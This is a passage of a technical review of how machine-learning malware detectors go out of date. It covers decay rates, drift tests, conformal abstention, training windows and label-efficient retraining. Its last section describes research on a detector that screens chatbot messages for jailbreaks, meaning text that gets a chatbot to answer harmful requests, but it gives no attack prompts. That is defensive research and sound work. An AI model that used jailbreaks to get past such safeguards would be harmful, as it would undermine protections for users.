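There is evidence that network data drift. Steier, Van Hegewald and colleagues (2024) found shifts in standard data sets for both intrusion detection and malware in *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*, a report by the research institute RAND for the US Air Force. Zhang found drift in logs from a working security operations centre, where analysts monitor an organisation's network for attacks. To make a detector more robust, Zhang added features that combine records from several computers instead of treating each computer separately.

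Steier and colleagues recommend that organisations measure how fast their own systems age. An organisation would divide its data by date, test how well a model trained on one segment does on others, and use the results to estimate what the report calls a data decay rate. It could then use that rate to estimate the system's shelf life, the time until it needs complete retraining.

The simplest way to do this is to assume that the score falls by a constant proportion each month. If it starts at $S_0$ and decays at rate $k$, then after $t$ months it is $S_0 e^{-kt}$, and it reaches the lowest acceptable score $S_{\min}$ after

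$$T = \frac{1}{k} \ln \frac{S_0}{S_{\min}}$$

months. With a starting F1 of 0.9, a minimum of 0.7 and a decay rate of 3% a month, the shelf life is a little over eight months.

Drebin shows that such an estimate can be badly wrong. Its AUT went from 0.75 in the first quarter to 0.74 in the third. With $k$ calculated from these two figures, the score would stay above 0.6 for about eight years, but it fell to 0.50 in the fifth quarter. An estimate from several years of old data would be more reliable, since the data would probably include some sudden drops, but it still could not predict when the next one would happen.

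Steier and colleagues also note that if only recent data are useful, a detector has fewer examples to learn from, which limits its accuracy even with retraining. An organisation whose detector decays quickly has to choose between a large training set that is partly out of date and a current one that may be too small.

### Why the rates differ

Published decay rates vary widely, even for Android. *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Drift in ML-Based Android Malware Detection* (Sabbah, Jarrar and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which the F1 of a classifier trained on a year of data fell from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months. Drebin lost almost nothing between its first quarter and its third. Some of the difference may come from where each measurement starts. If the 0.99 is a score on apps from the training year, it should be compared with Drebin's 0.85 on the random split, which also fell by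 0.10 as soon as Drebin was tested on later apps.

How fast a detector decays also depends on which malware is circulating. Haque and colleagues compared ten families that appear in every year of LAMDA up to 2024 and found that most kept fairly stable features. These included Airpush, one of the two families that accounted for most of the lost accuracy in Chow and colleagues' data. The features of the other, Dnotua, fluctuated strongly around 2017 and 2018, as did those of two more of the ten. A few such families could explain why a detector that still worked fairly well in 2016 failed so badly in 2017.

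Unfamiliar malware alone does not explain the differences between years. Haque and colleagues used a tool that sorts malware into families by the names that antivirus products give it. The share of malware it could not match to any other file rose from 52% in 2018 to 84% in 2021, yet detection improved between those years. Malware without a known family name may still closely resemble older malware in the features a detector uses.

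The learning method seems to matter less than the data. Sabbah and colleagues trained nine algorithms on Android apps from one year, tested them on apps from other years, and found no strong link between the type of algorithm and the amount of drift. They did not tune the algorithms, and tuning might reveal larger differences. The kind of features mattered more, as did whether the apps had run on real phones or in emulators (programs that imitate a phone). Balancing the numbers of malicious and harmless apps helped when malware was scarce, but neither balancing nor using language models stopped the decline.

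Zhang found that a detector retrained on recent Android apps hardly benefited from an updated list of features. The study used about 311,000 apps from 2015 to 2021. The first three months contained around 100,000 different features, such as function names and web addresses, and the total had reached 3.6 million by the end of 2021. Zhang retrained one model every month with a fresh selection of 20,000 features, and another with the 20,000 selected in early 2015. Their scores were almost the same throughout, although only about 2,100 of the original features still occurred in any app by the end. A model that was never retrained got steadily worse. The old features were still enough to separate malware from harmless apps, but the way the two kinds of app used them had changed, so a model needed recent examples to learn the new pattern.

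The steepest declines come from models that nobody updated, in LAMDA's case for up to eleven years. No antivirus company would leave a detector alone for that long, so these experiments measure how fast old training data goes out of date, not how well commercial products protect users. When Kan and colleagues retrained Drebin every month on all the apps so far, its AUT over four years was 0.79 instead of 0.50, and DeepDrebin's was 0.82 instead of 0.49. This required the correct label for each of the 201,490 test apps at the end of the month in which it appeared.

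## Noticing that a model is out of date: drift tests and abstention, 2017 to 2026

Hardly any organisation could label every new app each month, as Kan and colleagues' retraining of Drebin required. Retraining only when a model has gone out of date would take less work, and it would be safer to know in the meantime which of its answers to distrust. Researchers have tried counting a model's errors, comparing its new inputs with its old ones, and measuring how unusual each file is. A detector that uses the last method can abstain, which means it leaves the decision on an unusual file to a person.

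### Counting errors

João Gama and colleagues published a well-known method of monitoring errors, the Drift Detection Method, in 2004. After each labelled example, the program updates the share $p_i$ of the first $i$ examples that the model got wrong, and the standard deviation of that share,

$$s_i = \sqrt{\frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{i}}.$$

If nothing changes, $p_i + s_i$ tends to fall as the examples accumulate. The program stores the values of $p_i$ and $s_i$ when their sum is lowest, as $p_{\min}$ and $s_{\min}$. It issues a warning when $p_i + s_i$ reaches $p_{\min} + 2s_{\min}$ and an alarm when it reaches $p_{\min} + 3s_{\min}$. From the warning onwards it saves new examples, and after an alarm it trains a new model on them.

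Suppose a detector gets 50 of its first 1,000 files wrong, an error rate of 5% with a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. The warning level is then 6.4% and the alarm level 7.1%. If the detector starts getting 20% of new files wrong, it typically reaches the warning level after about 50 more files and the alarm level after about 100.

That is fast if the labels arrive with the files. If they took as long as EMBER2024's, the drift alarm would come three months late, however few files it needed. A security team gets some labels much sooner because its analysts investigate the detector's alarms, but these labels can hide the problem. In the earlier example with new malware families, the share of the detector's alarms that were false rose only from 8.7% to 11.5%. Given only the verdicts on those alarms, Gama's method would have issued a warning but no drift alarm, although recall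 had fallen from 95% to 69%.

### Comparing old files with new ones

A program can compare inputs as soon as they arrive, without any labels. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test does this for one feature at a time. For each value $v$ it takes the share of old files at or below that value, $F_{\text{old}}(v)$, and the same share of new files, and finds the largest gap:

$$D = \max_v \left| F_{\text{old}}(v) - F_{\text{new}}(v) \right|.$$

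If 30% of last year's files were smaller than one megabyte and 45% of this month's are, $D$ is at least 0.15. $D$ is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

With 100,000 files in each group, a gap of 0.006 is statistically significant at the 5% level, though it would hardly affect any detector. Testing each of EMBER2024's 2,568 features at that level would also produce about 128 false alarms on average when nothing had changed. The test can also miss new combinations of features. Suppose half of all programs used to be packed and the other half contacted the internet, but now half do both and the rest do neither. Neither feature's distribution has changed, yet every program now has a combination of the two that no earlier program had.

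Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) avoids this weakness by comparing whole files. It uses a measure of similarity between two files,

$$k(x, x') = e^{-\|x - x'\|^2/\sigma},$$

which is 1 for identical files and close to 0 for very different ones, with $\sigma$ set from the typical distance between files. The squared discrepancy is the average similarity among old files, plus the average among new files, minus twice the average between old and new. If files in each group have an average similarity of 0.6 to each other but only 0.5 to the other group, the result is $0.6 + 0.6 - 2 \times 0.5 = 0.2$. To judge whether 0.2 is large, the program shuffles the files between the two groups many times and recalculates. If hardly any shuffle gives a value that high, the groups probably differ.

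Clustering is another option. The program sorts files into groups of similar ones and calculates a silhouette coefficient for each file,

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)},$$

where $a$ is the average distance to the other files in its own cluster and $b$ the average distance to the files in the nearest other cluster. An average close to 1 means compact, well-separated clusters. The program clusters the first and second batches of files together, then the second and third, and reports drift if the average silhouette changes by more than a set amount. Steady drift can slip through. If every batch moves the same distance in the same direction, each pair of batches has the same shape as the pair before, and the silhouette stays the same.

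### Retraining only when the inputs change

*Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* uses clustering and MMD to trigger retraining, and adds a third trigger, a one-class support vector machine. This model draws a boundary around most of the files in a batch, without using labels. Suppose 5 of 50 files fall outside the boundary, so the ratio of files outside to files inside is 5/45, or 0.11. If 15 of the next 50 files fall outside, the ratio rises to 15/35, or 0.43. If the ratio changes by more than a chosen threshold, the change counts as drift, and the model draws a new boundary around the latest batch.

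The experiments use 23,190 malicious Android apps from five families, dated 2005 to 2020. Each model has to tell two families apart. One family arrives in date order in batches of 50 apps, with 30 for training and 20 for testing. The table gives average results for a small neural network over all 20 pairings of a drifting family with another family. The settings for each trigger balance accuracy against the amount of retraining.

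| When the model is retrained | Accuracy | Retraining avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 82.5% | all |
| When the clusters change | 94.8% | 58% |
| When the one-class ratio changes | 94.9% | 65% |
| When MMD finds a difference | 93.8% | 69% |
| Every batch | 96.7% | none |

The one-class trigger lowered accuracy by about two points and avoided about two thirds of the retraining. It also ran the fastest, because the program redraws its boundary only after finding drift. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* cites a similar result from an earlier study by Mishra and Stamp, in which clustering avoided about 40% of the retraining and kept accuracy within 0.5% of the level achieved by retraining on every batch.

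The 2026 comparison leaves out an obvious alternative, which is retraining on a fixed schedule. A model retrained on every third batch, regardless of drift, would also avoid about two thirds of the work and might be just as accurate. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether using drift to time the retraining helped or whether occasional retraining at any time would have been enough.

Other choices make the accuracies hard to apply to a working detector. The researchers had too few files for a separate tuning set, so they tuned their models on the test files, and they acknowledge that this gives an upper limit on performance. They also looked at the results when choosing each trigger's settings. They tested the models retrained on every batch on apps from that same batch, so they didn't measure how well those models handled later apps. Only one family in each pair changed over time,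 since the same 20 apps from the other family made up half of every test. If the model that was never retrained got all 20 right, its 82.5% accuracy means it recognised only about 65% of the apps from the changing family. The data included no harmless apps, so the effect on false alarms is unknown.

### Rules that change before accuracy does

A trigger is useful if the changes it measures tend to come with a loss of accuracy. The study of rule-based representations tests for such a link on the six largest families in EMBER2024. It divides the files into two-month windows and trains a small decision tree in each. A decision tree amounts to a list of rules, each with several conditions, such as a file having a certain kind of section and importing a certain library. The importance of feature $i$ is

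$$s_i = \sum_{r} \frac{n_{i,r}}{|r|},$$

where $n_{i,r}$ is the number of conditions in rule $r$ that use the feature and $|r|$ is the total number of conditions in the rule. The program then compares these importances from one window to the next. An analyst can read the rules and see what has changed, which is an advantage over a bare distance such as MMD.

For trees that separated two families, the best measure had an average rank correlation of 0.42 with the change in accuracy in the following window (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). The correlation was 0.81 for one family and 0.09 for another. For trees that separated a family from harmless files, which is closer to a detector's job, the strongest average correlation was only about 0.2 in magnitude. That average combined opposite results, with a correlation of 0.8 for the family Wacatac and −0.85 for Cosmu. With shorter windows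 of two weeks, the best average was only 0.11.

These correlations are also very uncertain. If the windows cover just the 64 weeks of EMBER2024, each correlation is calculated from about six points, so even a correlation of 0.8 could easily be due to chance. Because the study tried many measures, the best of them probably looks better than it would on new data.

### A p-value for each file

An outdated model is still right about many files, so a warning about the whole model is a blunt instrument. Jordaney, Sharad and colleagues (2017), in *Transcend*, proposed a way to check each prediction separately. It borrows its calculations from conformal prediction, a statistical method for attaching a guaranteed level of confidence to predictions, and works as follows:

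1. The existing detector classifies the new file as usual.
2. The program calculates a nonconformity score $\alpha$, which is higher for files that fit the predicted class less well. For a random forest, the score can be the share of trees that vote against the predicted class. For Drebin, it is higher the closer the app lies to the boundary between malicious and harmless.
3. The program compares this score with the scores of past examples of the predicted class. The result is a p-value, roughly the share of past examples that were at least as strange.
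4. If the p-value is below the threshold for that class, the program rejects the prediction and sends the file to an analyst.

With $n$ past examples, the usual formula in conformal prediction is

$$p = \frac{\#\{i : \alpha_i \ge \alpha_{\text{new}}\} + 1}{n + 1},$$

which counts the new file along with the old ones. Suppose a detector calls an app harmless, and 3 of 99 past harmless apps are at least as strange. Then $p = (3+1)/(99+1) = 0.04$. If the threshold for harmless apps is 0.05, the app goes to an analyst. Barbero and colleagues leave out the new file, which gives 3/99, or 0.03, and the same decision.

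If the new app came from the same distribution as the 99 old ones, its p-value would have at most a 5% chance of being 0.05 or less. One low p-value may therefore come from an unusual app of a familiar kind, but many low p-values are evidence of drift.

Each class has its own threshold because malicious and harmless files may differ in how varied they are. The program tries many pairs of thresholds on past files with known labels and keeps the pair that gives the best results on accepted files without rejecting more than a set share of files.

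The p-values for the two classes are calculated separately, so both can be low, whereas a detector's own probabilities must add up to 1.

### What Transcend rejected

In *Machine Learning Techniques for Evolving Threats*, Jordaney (2019) trained Drebin on Android apps from 2010 to 2012 and tested it on 9,000 apps from a second collection that runs to 2014. Half of the test apps were malicious.

| | All apps | Accepted | Rejected |
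|---|---|---|---|
| Malware caught | 1,610 | 1,610 | 0 |
| Malware missed | 2,890 | 504 | 2,386 |
| Harmless apps passed | 4,498 | 4,257 | 241 |
| False alarms | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Recall was 76% among the accepted apps, compared with 36% for all apps, but the detector caught no more malware than before. Any improvement depends on what people do with the 2,627 rejected apps (29% of the total). In this test, 91% of them were malware that the detector would have missed, but real app collections contain far less malware. If 10% of apps were malicious and the rejection rate for each class stayed the same, nearly half of the rejected apps would be harmless ones that the detector had classified correctly.

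Jordaney then added the rejected apps to the training data with their correct labels and tested the retrained detector on another 9,000 apps from the newer collection. Recall rose to 94%, while false alarms went from 2 to 87 out of 4,500 harmless apps.

Thresholds on Drebin's own probabilities did worse than thresholds on p-values. Jordaney set each threshold so that a quarter of past correct predictions fell below it. With p-values, the detector accepted 40% of the malware and caught 90% of what it accepted. With probabilities, it accepted 12% and caught 67% of those. Without thresholds, it would have caught 32% of the malware that the probability thresholds rejected, but none of the malware that the p-value thresholds rejected.

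A stricter threshold soon makes the detector reject too many predictions. With p-value thresholds at the median instead of the first quartile, it accepted predictions for only 9% of malware and 41% of harmless apps, and many of the rejected predictions were right.

Jordaney also trained a classifier to name families of Windows malware, but left the Tracur family out of the training data. The classifier assigned most of the Tracur files to two other families, some with a probability above 50%. The files' p-values were close to zero for every family in the training data, a clear sign that they belonged to none of those families.

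### A fairer test

Barbero and colleagues objected that the Android experiment had made drift too easy to find. It joined two separate collections, and its training and test malware differed much more than malware from successive periods normally does. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, was 697 in the original test and averaged 190 in theirs. Their Android data closely resembled those in *TESSERACT* in size, dates and share of malware, and they also trained Drebin on apps from 2014.

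The original Transcend was also far too slow to be practical. To score past examples fairly, it trained a new model for each one, with that example left out. Barbero and colleagues estimated that this would take 1.9 years of processor time on their data. Their version, Transcendent, offers faster methods. The inductive evaluator trains a model on part of the old data and calculates the comparison scores on the rest, which took 11.5 hours. The cross-conformal evaluator divides the old data into ten parts and scores each part with a model trained on the other nine. The ten models then vote on whether to accept a prediction. This took about 36 hours, but it uses all the old data and depends less on how the data is split.

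The table gives the area under time for F1 over the four test years.

| Version | All apps | Accepted apps | Rejected apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inductive | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| Cross-conformal | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.06 |

The detector's F1 on accepted apps stayed above 0.8 for about two years with the inductive version. When thresholds on the detector's own probabilities were used to decide which apps to accept, F1 on those apps was only 0.39 and 0.53 over the four years.

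F1 ignores harmless apps that a detector correctly passes, so it is zero for any group in which the detector catches no malware. An F1 of zero for the apps that the inductive version rejected therefore does not show that the detector would have misclassified all of them, as Barbero and colleagues conclude it would have. The apps that Jordaney's test rejected would also have an F1 of zero, although 241 of them were harmless and correctly classified. The scores for accepted apps also need caution, because they leave out all the malware still waiting for an analyst.

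Transcendent also worked on Windows programs and PDF files. Barbero and colleagues trained a detector on Windows programs from the first five months of 2017. When a wave of unfamiliar malware arrived in the sixth month, Transcendent rejected more files and made no additional errors on those it accepted. On PDF files, which changed little, the detector's own probabilities were much more reliable than on Android apps. This suggests that probabilities fail mainly when the data drift.

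A rising rejection rate could also trigger retraining, as Barbero and colleagues recommend. But in the study of decision-tree rules, the rate correlated only weakly with changes in accuracy, with an average correlation of 0.23 for the inductive version and −0.08 for the cross-conformal one. Those tests used small trees to distinguish malware families, so the results may not apply to Drebin, but they do suggest that the rejection rate should not be the only trigger.

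### Distance from every known family

CADE, the 2021 system by Yang and colleagues, takes another approach to strange files. It first trains an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each file's features into a short list of numbers and then tries to restore the original. Training also uses pairs of files with known families. For files $i$ and $j$ whose compressed versions are a distance $d_{ij}$ apart, the network pays a penalty of

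$$d_{ij}^2 \ \text{ if the families are the same}, \qquad \max(0,\, m - d_{ij})^2 \ \text{ if they differ}.$$

The autoencoder is contrastive because its penalty pulls files of one family together and pushes files of different families at least a distance $m$ apart.

Each family's centre is the average of its compressed files. CADE measures how far a new file is from each centre and compares that distance with what is normal for the family. Suppose files in a family have a median distance of 2.0 from its centre and typically deviate from that median by 0.5. A new file at a distance of 4.5 is $(4.5 - 2.0)/0.5 = 5$ typical deviations above the median. CADE treats a file as drifting if this figure exceeds 3.5 for every family, and it ranks drifting files so that analysts can start with the most distant.

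CADE also explains each rejection. It looks for a small set of features that, if copied from a typical file in the nearest family to the rejected file, would bring the rejected file close to the family's centre. An analyst might learn, for example, that an app resembles a known family except for two new permissions, which a p-value would not show.

Yang and colleagues tested CADE on Android malware families and network attack types by leaving one class out of training at a time, much as Jordaney did with Tracur. CADE identified the missing class accurately. This test suits a distance-based method because a whole new family may be far from all the old ones. Gradual change within a family is probably harder to detect.

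The CADE paper's comparison with conformal scoring does not settle which approach is better because, as Barbero and colleagues point out, it used an arbitrary nonconformity score and left out Transcend's thresholds. The two methods are compatible, since a distance like CADE's could serve as the nonconformity score.

### Harmless changes and invisible ones

Methods that use no labels can raise an alarm when nothing is wrong. For instance, MMD may well react when harmless apps start using new Android functions, even if the detector remains as accurate as before. These false alarms can lead a team to label apps and retrain unnecessarily, or to start ignoring alarms and possibly miss a real one.

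These methods can also miss a real failure. MMD, the p-values and CADE's distances are all calculated from a file's features and from models trained earlier. If the distribution of features $P(x)$ stays the same, so does the distribution of all these numbers, even if the correct labels change. No unlabelled test on the same features could therefore reveal the spyware in the earlier example of strict concept drift, however much data it had, though a test on better features might.

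The choice of nonconformity score creates a further blind spot. In the Drebin tests, an app counts as strange if it is close to the boundary between the classes. A new malicious app with few suspicious features may lie far on the harmless side and so get a high p-value, even if it is unlike any app in the training data.

Checking a random sample of the files that raised no alarm can reveal failures of both kinds. In the earlier example, the detector at first missed 50 malicious files among the 8,960 it did not flag, and later missed 310 among 9,220. Analysts who examined 200 randomly chosen unflagged files would have found about one missed file on average at first and about seven later. The check cannot find a failure that affects very few files, but it does not depend on how the inputs have changed.

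### Who examines the rejected files

Wirkuttis and Klein wanted people and AI to work together, and abstention is a specific way to divide the work. It is practical only if there are enough people to review the rejected cases. Barbero and colleagues set their thresholds to reject less than 15% of apps. The rejection rate rose each year as the data drifted, and Transcendent rejected about 26 apps a day on average. They compare this with an earlier estimate that an average company can label 80 files a day.

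The comparison depends on the sample size. The sample contained only about 135 apps a day, so Transcendent was rejecting roughly a fifth of them. Jordaney mentions that the antivirus company McAfee reported having to analyse a million files a day. Even if 99% of those were already known, a fifth of the rest would be 2,000 files a day, 25 times as many as an average company can label.

A team can choose thresholds that reject fewer cases. When Barbero and colleagues minimized rejections while keeping F1 at 0.8 or more on past data, the rejection rate stayed below 10%, but accuracy on the accepted apps declined over time. A team can also send some rejected cases to an automatic check instead of a person. For example, a website could ask for proof of identity when an account is almost certainly fake, and present a puzzle that most people can solve when the account is only doubtful.

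Drift tests and abstention don't stop a model from ageing. As fewer new files resemble its training data, the model has to reject more files or make more mistakes. When Barbero and colleagues required all ten models in the cross-conformal version of Transcendent to agree before accepting a prediction, the system eventually rejected every app.

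## Relearning from new examples when labels are scarce, 2016 to 2026

A detector that rejects most new files is of little use until it learns from newer ones, but most teams have few labels to train it with. Even a team with a correct label for every file, as in Kan and colleagues' monthly retraining of Drebin, would sometimes do better to leave out the oldest files, which may be misleading.

### How much of the past to keep

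Steier and colleagues described the choice between a small, current training set and a larger one that is partly out of date. Chance has more influence on what a detector learns from the small set. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) traces research on this trade-off back to 1991.

If a detector learns from the latest $w$ examples, a rule's error rate on those examples can differ from its error rate today by roughly

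$$E(w) = \sqrt{\frac{d}{w}} + \Delta w.$$

The first term comes from chance and the second from drift. The drift $\Delta$ is the most that any rule's error rate can change between one example and the next. The complexity $d$ is the largest number of examples that the available rules could label in every possible way. For rules that add up weighted features, like Drebin's, $d$ is the number of features plus one.

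A learner that picks the rule with the fewest errors in the window may end up with one that is worse than the best by up to $2E(w)$, so $E(w)$ should be as small as possible. Setting its derivative to zero gives the best window:

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{d}\,w^{-3/2} + \Delta = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad w^* = \left(\frac{d}{4\Delta^2}\right)^{1/3}.$$

With $d = 10$ and $\Delta = 0.0001$, a rule's error rate can change by up to one percentage point every 100 examples. The best window is then about 630 examples, and $E$ is 0.19, of which 0.13 comes from chance and 0.06 from drift. If drift is eight times as fast, the best window shrinks to a quarter of that, about 157 examples, and $E$ doubles to 0.38.

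Complex models need more examples than simple ones, so their training window has to reach further back and include more outdated data. A simple model trained on recent data can therefore beat a complex one trained on more data, as *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (2025) argues for financial forecasts. It recommends choosing the model and the window together.

The theory determines how the error grows with $d$ and $\Delta$ but leaves out constant factors, which the formula above sets to one, so the 630 is only an illustration. For a realistic detector, the formula may give no useful limit. For a linear rule on EMBER2024's 2,568 features, with the same drift as before, the best window is about 4,000 examples and $E$ is 1.2, which is not a useful limit because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

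The formula also assumes that the examples are independent, each has a correct label, and drift never exceeds a known limit $\Delta$. Malware often arrives in batches of near-identical files, which are not independent, and nobody knows $\Delta$ in advance.

Mazzetto and Upfal found a way to choose a window without knowing $\Delta$. Their program starts with the latest example and tries doubling the window at each step. It compares the latest $r$ examples with the latest $2r$ and finds the rule whose error rate differs most between the two sets. If chance could explain the difference, the program doubles the window. Otherwise it stops at $r$. They prove that the resulting error is within a constant factor of what the best window could guarantee. However, searching all possible rules for the largest difference can be very hard when the rules are complex. *Model Assessment and Selection under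 Temporal Distribution Shift* (2024) uses a similar comparison to estimate how well a model performs now. If the data have been stable for a while, its method does about as well as one given the length of the stable period.

Zhang's three-month window and Kan and colleagues' decision to keep everything were simpler and worked well, but both relied on a correct label for every example.

### Who supplies the labels

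Periodic retraining updates a model in batches, for example once a month. Online updating changes it after every labelled example, as the Android detectors DroidOL and Casandra do with each newly labelled app. An online model can follow a sudden change sooner, but only if labels arrive quickly. If each label takes three months to arrive, updating every minute has little advantage over updating every month.

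A team can reduce the need for labels in two ways, both of which work with either kind of updating. In active learning, people label only a few selected examples, as the analysts who worked with AI2 did. In pseudo-labeling, the model labels new examples itself and then trains on those labels as if they were correct.

The simplest rule for active learning is uncertainty sampling. If $p$ is the model's probability that an app is malicious, its uncertainty is $1 - \max(p, 1-p)$, and analysts label the apps with the highest uncertainty. An app with a probability of 0.55 has an uncertainty of 0.45 and probably goes to an analyst. But if the model gives apps from a new malware family probabilities of around 0.02, their uncertainty is also around 0.02, and nobody labels them.

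### Choosing which apps to label

*Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection* (Chen, Ding and Wagner, 2023) tried to find such families sooner. It used about 320,000 apps from 2012 to 2018 in the API Graph collection and about 100,000 from 2019 to 2021 in AndroZoo. About 10% of the apps in each set were malicious. The six-month drop in F1 that Sabbah and colleagues cite comes from this paper.

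The detector's encoder turns an app's features into a shorter list of numbers, and its classifier uses this list to decide whether the app is malicious. CADE's encoder pushed two malware families as far apart as it pushed malware from harmless apps. Chen and colleagues found that when most of the data were harmless, CADE often placed new malware families near harmless apps. In one example, about half of the apps from an unfamiliar family called Admogo landed in or near the harmless group.

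Their encoder uses two levels of similarity, which is why they call the method hierarchical contrastive learning. For two apps whose lists are a distance $d_{ij}$ apart, the penalty during training depends on a chosen margin $m$:

| Pair of apps | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Both from the same malware family | $d_{ij}$ |
| Both harmless, or malicious and from different families | $\max(0,\, d_{ij} - m)$ |
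| One malicious and one harmless | $\max(0,\, 2m - d_{ij})$ |

With $m = 1$, two malicious apps from different families at a distance of 1.4 incur a penalty of 0.4, which pulls them together. A malicious and a harmless app at the same distance incur a penalty of 0.6, which pushes them apart. The program averages each of the three kinds of penalty, then adds those averages to a weighted penalty for the classifier's errors. After this training, the encoder placed the Admogo apps among the other malware, although it had never trained on that family.

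To choose apps for labelling, the program works as follows:

1. The detector classifies a new app, and the program treats the answer as correct for the moment.
2. The program finds the app's nearest neighbours among the training apps, whose true labels it knows.
3. It calculates the penalty that the app would incur if the detector's answer were right. Chen and colleagues call this the pseudo-loss:

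$$\underset{\text{same label}}{\operatorname{mean}} \max(0,\, d_{ij} - m) \;+\; \underset{\text{other label}}{\operatorname{mean}} \max(0,\, 2m - d_{ij}) \;-\; \lambda \ln p_i.$$

4. People label the apps with the highest pseudo-loss, and the model continues training with the new labels included.

The first term compares the app with neighbours whose label matches the detector's answer, and the second compares it with neighbours that have the other label. In the last term, $p_i$ is the detector's probability for its own answer and $\lambda$ is a fixed weight. Suppose the detector classifies an app as harmless, and the app's harmless neighbours are at a distance of 0.8 and its malicious ones at 0.9. With $m = 1$, the first term is 0 and the second is 1.1. If the app had only harmless neighbours, all at 0.8, both terms would be 0. The pseudo-loss is therefore high for apps that lie between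 the two groups, even when the detector is confident. But it can be low for a new malicious app that the encoder places in the middle of the harmless group.

### What a few labels can do

For each collection, Chen and colleagues trained on the first year and used the next six months to choose the model's settings. Each month after that, they selected apps, updated the model and tested it on the following month. The table gives the average percentage of malware missed. The comparison method is a linear support vector machine (SVM) with uncertainty sampling, which was usually the best of the earlier methods.

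| Labels per month | API Graph: SVM | API Graph: new method | AndroZoo: SVM | AndroZoo: new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 48.8 | 27.7 |
| 100 | 15.4 | 13.7 | 43.1 | 27.4 |
| 200 | 14.1 | 9.4 | 40.3 | 27.7 |
| 400 | 12.9 | 7.8 | 34.7 | 21.5 |

The new method wrongly flagged at most about 0.5% of harmless apps. Without updates, a single classifier missed 38% of the API Graph malware. With 50 new labels a month, the SVM missed 17% and the new method 15%, so most of the improvement at that budget came from the new labels themselves. The choice of method mattered more with larger budgets and on the AndroZoo apps, though raising the budget from 50 to 200 labels a month did not help the new method on AndroZoo.

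Chen and colleagues report that their method reduces labelling work eightfold. On API Graph, it reached an average F1 of 89% with 50 labels a month, while the best earlier method needed 400. The saving depends heavily on the target F1. The SVM reached 88.4% with 100 labels, so for a target of 88% the saving might be only twofold. Chen and colleagues also built an improved version of CADE, which reached 89% with 200 labels, four times as many as their own method needed.

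Both parts of the method contributed. With 200 labels a month on API Graph, the SVM had an F1 of 88.5%. The new encoder with ordinary uncertainty sampling had 91.5%, and the pseudo-loss with a non-hierarchical encoder had 91.6%. The new encoder and the pseudo-loss together reached 92.7%.

Mecor, a family of ransomware (malware that demands payment from its victims), shows how the choice of apps to label can matter. In June 2014, the SVM and the new method both missed every Mecor app, and these made up 47% of the malware they missed. The new method then selected some Mecor apps for labelling, and its F1 rose from 0.83 in June to 0.94 in July. The SVM's uncertainty sampling selected none, and its F1 stayed low for the rest of the year.

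A detector can be retrained from scratch, called a cold start, or by continuing to train the existing model, called a warm start. A month's new labels may make up less than 1% of the training set, so a model trained from scratch may learn little from them. In a warm start, the model already handles most old examples well, so the new ones cause the largest errors and have the most influence on training. With 200 labels a month on API Graph, a warm start raised the F1 of an ordinary neural network from 87.0% to 88.5%. Chen and colleagues conclude that warm starts are better for neural networks in malware detection, although in their own results a warm start lowered the F1 of the improved CADE from 78% to 68% with 400 labels a month on AndroZoo.

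These tests simulated analysts using antivirus verdicts that Chen and colleagues collected later, so the labels were available immediately and benefited from hindsight. The AndroZoo malware was also relatively clear-cut, since more than 15 antivirus products had flagged each app. Real analysts would be slower and make more mistakes.

### A model that learns from its own mistakes

DroidEvolver, an Android malware detector from 2019, needs no human labels after its initial training. It combines the votes of five linear models and keeps a small buffer of apps that represent current data. When a new app differs from those in the buffer, the program checks which models seem out of date. The remaining models vote on a pseudo-label for the app, and the outdated ones learn from it. If the vote is wrong, the outdated models learn the same mistake.

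Zeliang Kan and three colleagues re-examined DroidEvolver in 2021. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, they found that the detector quickly gets worse because it trains on labels it assigned itself.

Training a detector on its own predictions, called pseudo-labels, tends to strengthen whatever it already does with most of a malware family. As a simplified example, suppose 100 apps from a new family arrive in a month and the detector recognises 30 of them. It then trains on 30 apps labelled malicious and 70 labelled harmless. If the updated model gives similar apps the more common label, it will miss nearly the whole family the next month. If the detector had recognised 70 of the first 100, the updated model would catch nearly all of the family.

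Chen, Zhang and colleagues, in *Is It Overkill?* (2023), measured how much pseudo-labels hurt DroidEvolver's performance on Android apps from 2015 and 2016. They trained it on the first three months and then gave it 1,000 random apps a month. Its F1 was around 0.6 to 0.7 with its own pseudo-labels and above 0.8 with true labels, and the gap appeared in the first month of testing. They did not have DroidEvolver's original data and used Drebin's features, so these scores may differ from those in the original setting. The comparison is still informative because only the source of the labels changed.

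Wrong labels also affect whether it helps to add new features, such as the names of functions that no earlier app called. Zhang found that a detector retrained with true labels did just as well with its original feature list as with an updated one. *Is It Overkill?* reports the same result when the researchers cut the training data to a quarter, kept 10,000 or 50,000 features instead of 20,000, or used other types of model. DroidEvolver also did equally well with either list when it had true labels, but with pseudo-labels, updating the list improved its F1. New features may help the models recognise unfamiliar apps, so that fewer pseudo-labels are wrong. The experiment did not test this explanation, and it covered only two years.

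Many systems train only on pseudo-labels the model assigns with high confidence. This removes some errors, but Barbero and colleagues found that a detector's own probabilities are least reliable when the data drift. The apps the model labels confidently also tend to resemble its training data, so it learns less from them about what has changed.

### Self-labelling on misuse prompts

Companies train chatbots to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is text that gets a chatbot to answer one anyway, and a detector can screen messages for jailbreaks before they reach the chatbot. For *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries dated February to December 2023. They found that a detector could keep up with new jailbreaks by using its own labels.

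The detector was Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model further trained to separate jailbreaks from harmless queries. When it was trained on the first month and never updated, its false negative rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. The table compares weekly retraining on the detector's own labels with weekly retraining on true labels, by the percentage of jailbreaks missed at a fixed rate of false alarms.

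| Initial labels and false positive rate | No updates | Own labels, weekly | True labels, weekly |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month, 0.1% | 4.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
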